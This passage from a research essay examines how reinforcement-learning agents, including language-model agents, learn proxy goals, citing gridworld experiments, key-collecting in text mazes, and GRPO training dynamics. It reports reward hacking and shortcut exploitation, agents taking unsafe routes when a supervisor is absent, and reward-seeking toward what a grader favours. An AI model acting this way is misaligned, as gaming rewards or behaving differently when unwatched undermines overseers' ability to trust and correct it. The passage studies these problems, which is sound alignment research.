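- a bonus for randomness in the model's output

None of them closed the gap. The exploration prompt only delayed the shortcut, and a larger bonus for randomness made the output incoherent.

Exploration can't be the whole explanation. In the boat race, a model that tried laps would find that they earn no more than going back and forth. In the absent supervisor grid, the safe route earns less visible reward whenever the supervisor is away. All four remedies help a model find more visible reward, so there was little reason to expect them to raise the hidden score. Leike and colleagues had argued in 2017 that an agent gains reward by becoming more robust, but that a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault.

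The lava result is more encouraging because validation scores closely tracked training scores. If the validation levels had the shifted bridge, as in the original test, the language models succeeded where A2C and Rainbow had failed. Since the goal stays in place, this is evidence about how robust their skill is, not about which goal they learned.

### Heading for the water

The island grid gives the closest example of a proxy learned under a correct reward. The agent has to reach a goal without falling into the surrounding water, and the episode ends if it falls in. It loses 1 point per step and earns about 45 points in total if it reaches the goal quickly. The three smaller models learned to walk into the water.

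Suppose the agent wanders for 50 steps in three of a group's four episodes, scoring −50 each time, and falls into the water after three steps in the fourth, scoring −3. The average score is about −38, so the drowning episode has a normalized advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training therefore reinforces falling into the water early, unless one of the four episodes reaches the goal.

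The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the models mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. The policy does badly even in training, so this isn't goal misgeneralization as the 2022 papers define it. Training reinforced this poor behavior because the alternatives were worse. Adding a cell that ends the episode but looks nothing like water would help show whether the models were drawn to the water itself or to ending the episode early.

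A2C and Rainbow both solved this grid after entering the water more than 100 times. They explore at random, so they sometimes reach the goal by luck. Prior knowledge therefore seems to have helped the language models with the lava and hurt the smaller ones on the island.

### A key with no door

A language model can also move towards the wrong object even when it has been told the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B in text mazes, with instructions to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

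In another maze, two routes were equally short and one of them had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key.

This resembles the behavior of the Keys and Chests agents, which collected keys they couldn't use. Those agents learned to value keys from the reward in their training levels, whereas GPT-OSS-20B had no training in these mazes. Its attraction to the key presumably came from its earlier training, in which keys usually had a use, or from the instructions, which explained what keys and doors do. The attraction was also much weaker, since the model ignored the key in most runs without a door and nearly always reached the goal.

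Rotating or reflecting the maze did not significantly change the model's performance. A small network that had learned "always go right" would have failed this test.

### Do the results from small networks carry over?

The best reason to think language-model agents learn proxy goals is that training on reward alone can't separate the intended goal from a proxy that earns just as much, whatever the size of the network. *Spurious Tool Use* found shortcuts in tool-using language models, and these depended on how reliable the cue was, as the corner proxy did in the mazes.

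The main reason for doubt is that a language model knows what cheese is before it trains in the gridworld, whereas a small network has to learn this from the same levels that make the corner a reliable cue. A language model told to fetch the cheese may already be trying to do so before its first reward, and nothing in training would then favor replacing that goal with reaching the corner.

How much this protects the intended goal depends on how common each goal is at the start. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for GRPO. If a behaviour occurs in a share π of episodes and has an average advantage Ā, each batch of training raises its log-weight by

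Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Suppose a model reasons about the cheese in 60% of episodes and about the corner in 6%, and both earn the same advantage. Reasoning about the cheese then gains ten times as much log-weight per batch. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes similar rich-get-richer dynamics. The same arithmetic would favour the proxy if the model began with a strong attraction to keys. Brown and Young's small agents also kept preferences from earlier goals, but a designer knows far less about what a language model has already learned.

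The formula also helps to explain why models exploit some faulty rewards quickly and others hardly at all. In the boat race, going back and forth was easy to discover by chance, so training could reinforce it at once. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable flaws. They learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), 13 leading tool-using models exploited shortcuts in between 0% and 13.9% of cases. Results from one model and one grid are therefore a poor guide to how often other models will exploit a faulty reward. None of these figures measures proxies learned under a correct reward.

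Earlier training can also teach a model good behaviour that generalizes. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved behaviour well outside the areas covered in training. Small maze networks have not shown comparable generalization.

A language model can learn proxies that a small maze network cannot, such as "do whatever the grader likes". Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, introduced a test for this that works much like a distinguishing level. They took models at different stages of reinforcement learning and used made-up documents to teach them that the grader wants one thing and some other authority, such as the user, wants another. They then tracked which of the two the models followed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*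 (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the reward-seeking effect, so it isn't an inevitable result of such training.

Varied training weakened the corner proxy, but it might encourage reward-seeking. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training tasks are diverse enough. A plausible reason is that pleasing the grader works in every task, while a habit such as going to the corner works in only a few. The toy model doesn't show how much variety a real model would need.

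Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure such effects. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers have tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework could help explain the result of a direct test of whether proxies from small grids carry over to language models, though it doesn't settle that question itself. A researcher could train a language model in a text version of the corner maze, with and without a sentence naming the cheese as the goal, and then move the cheese. Measuring how often the model reasoned about the cheese and the corner throughout training could show whether the sentence prevented the proxy or only delayed it.
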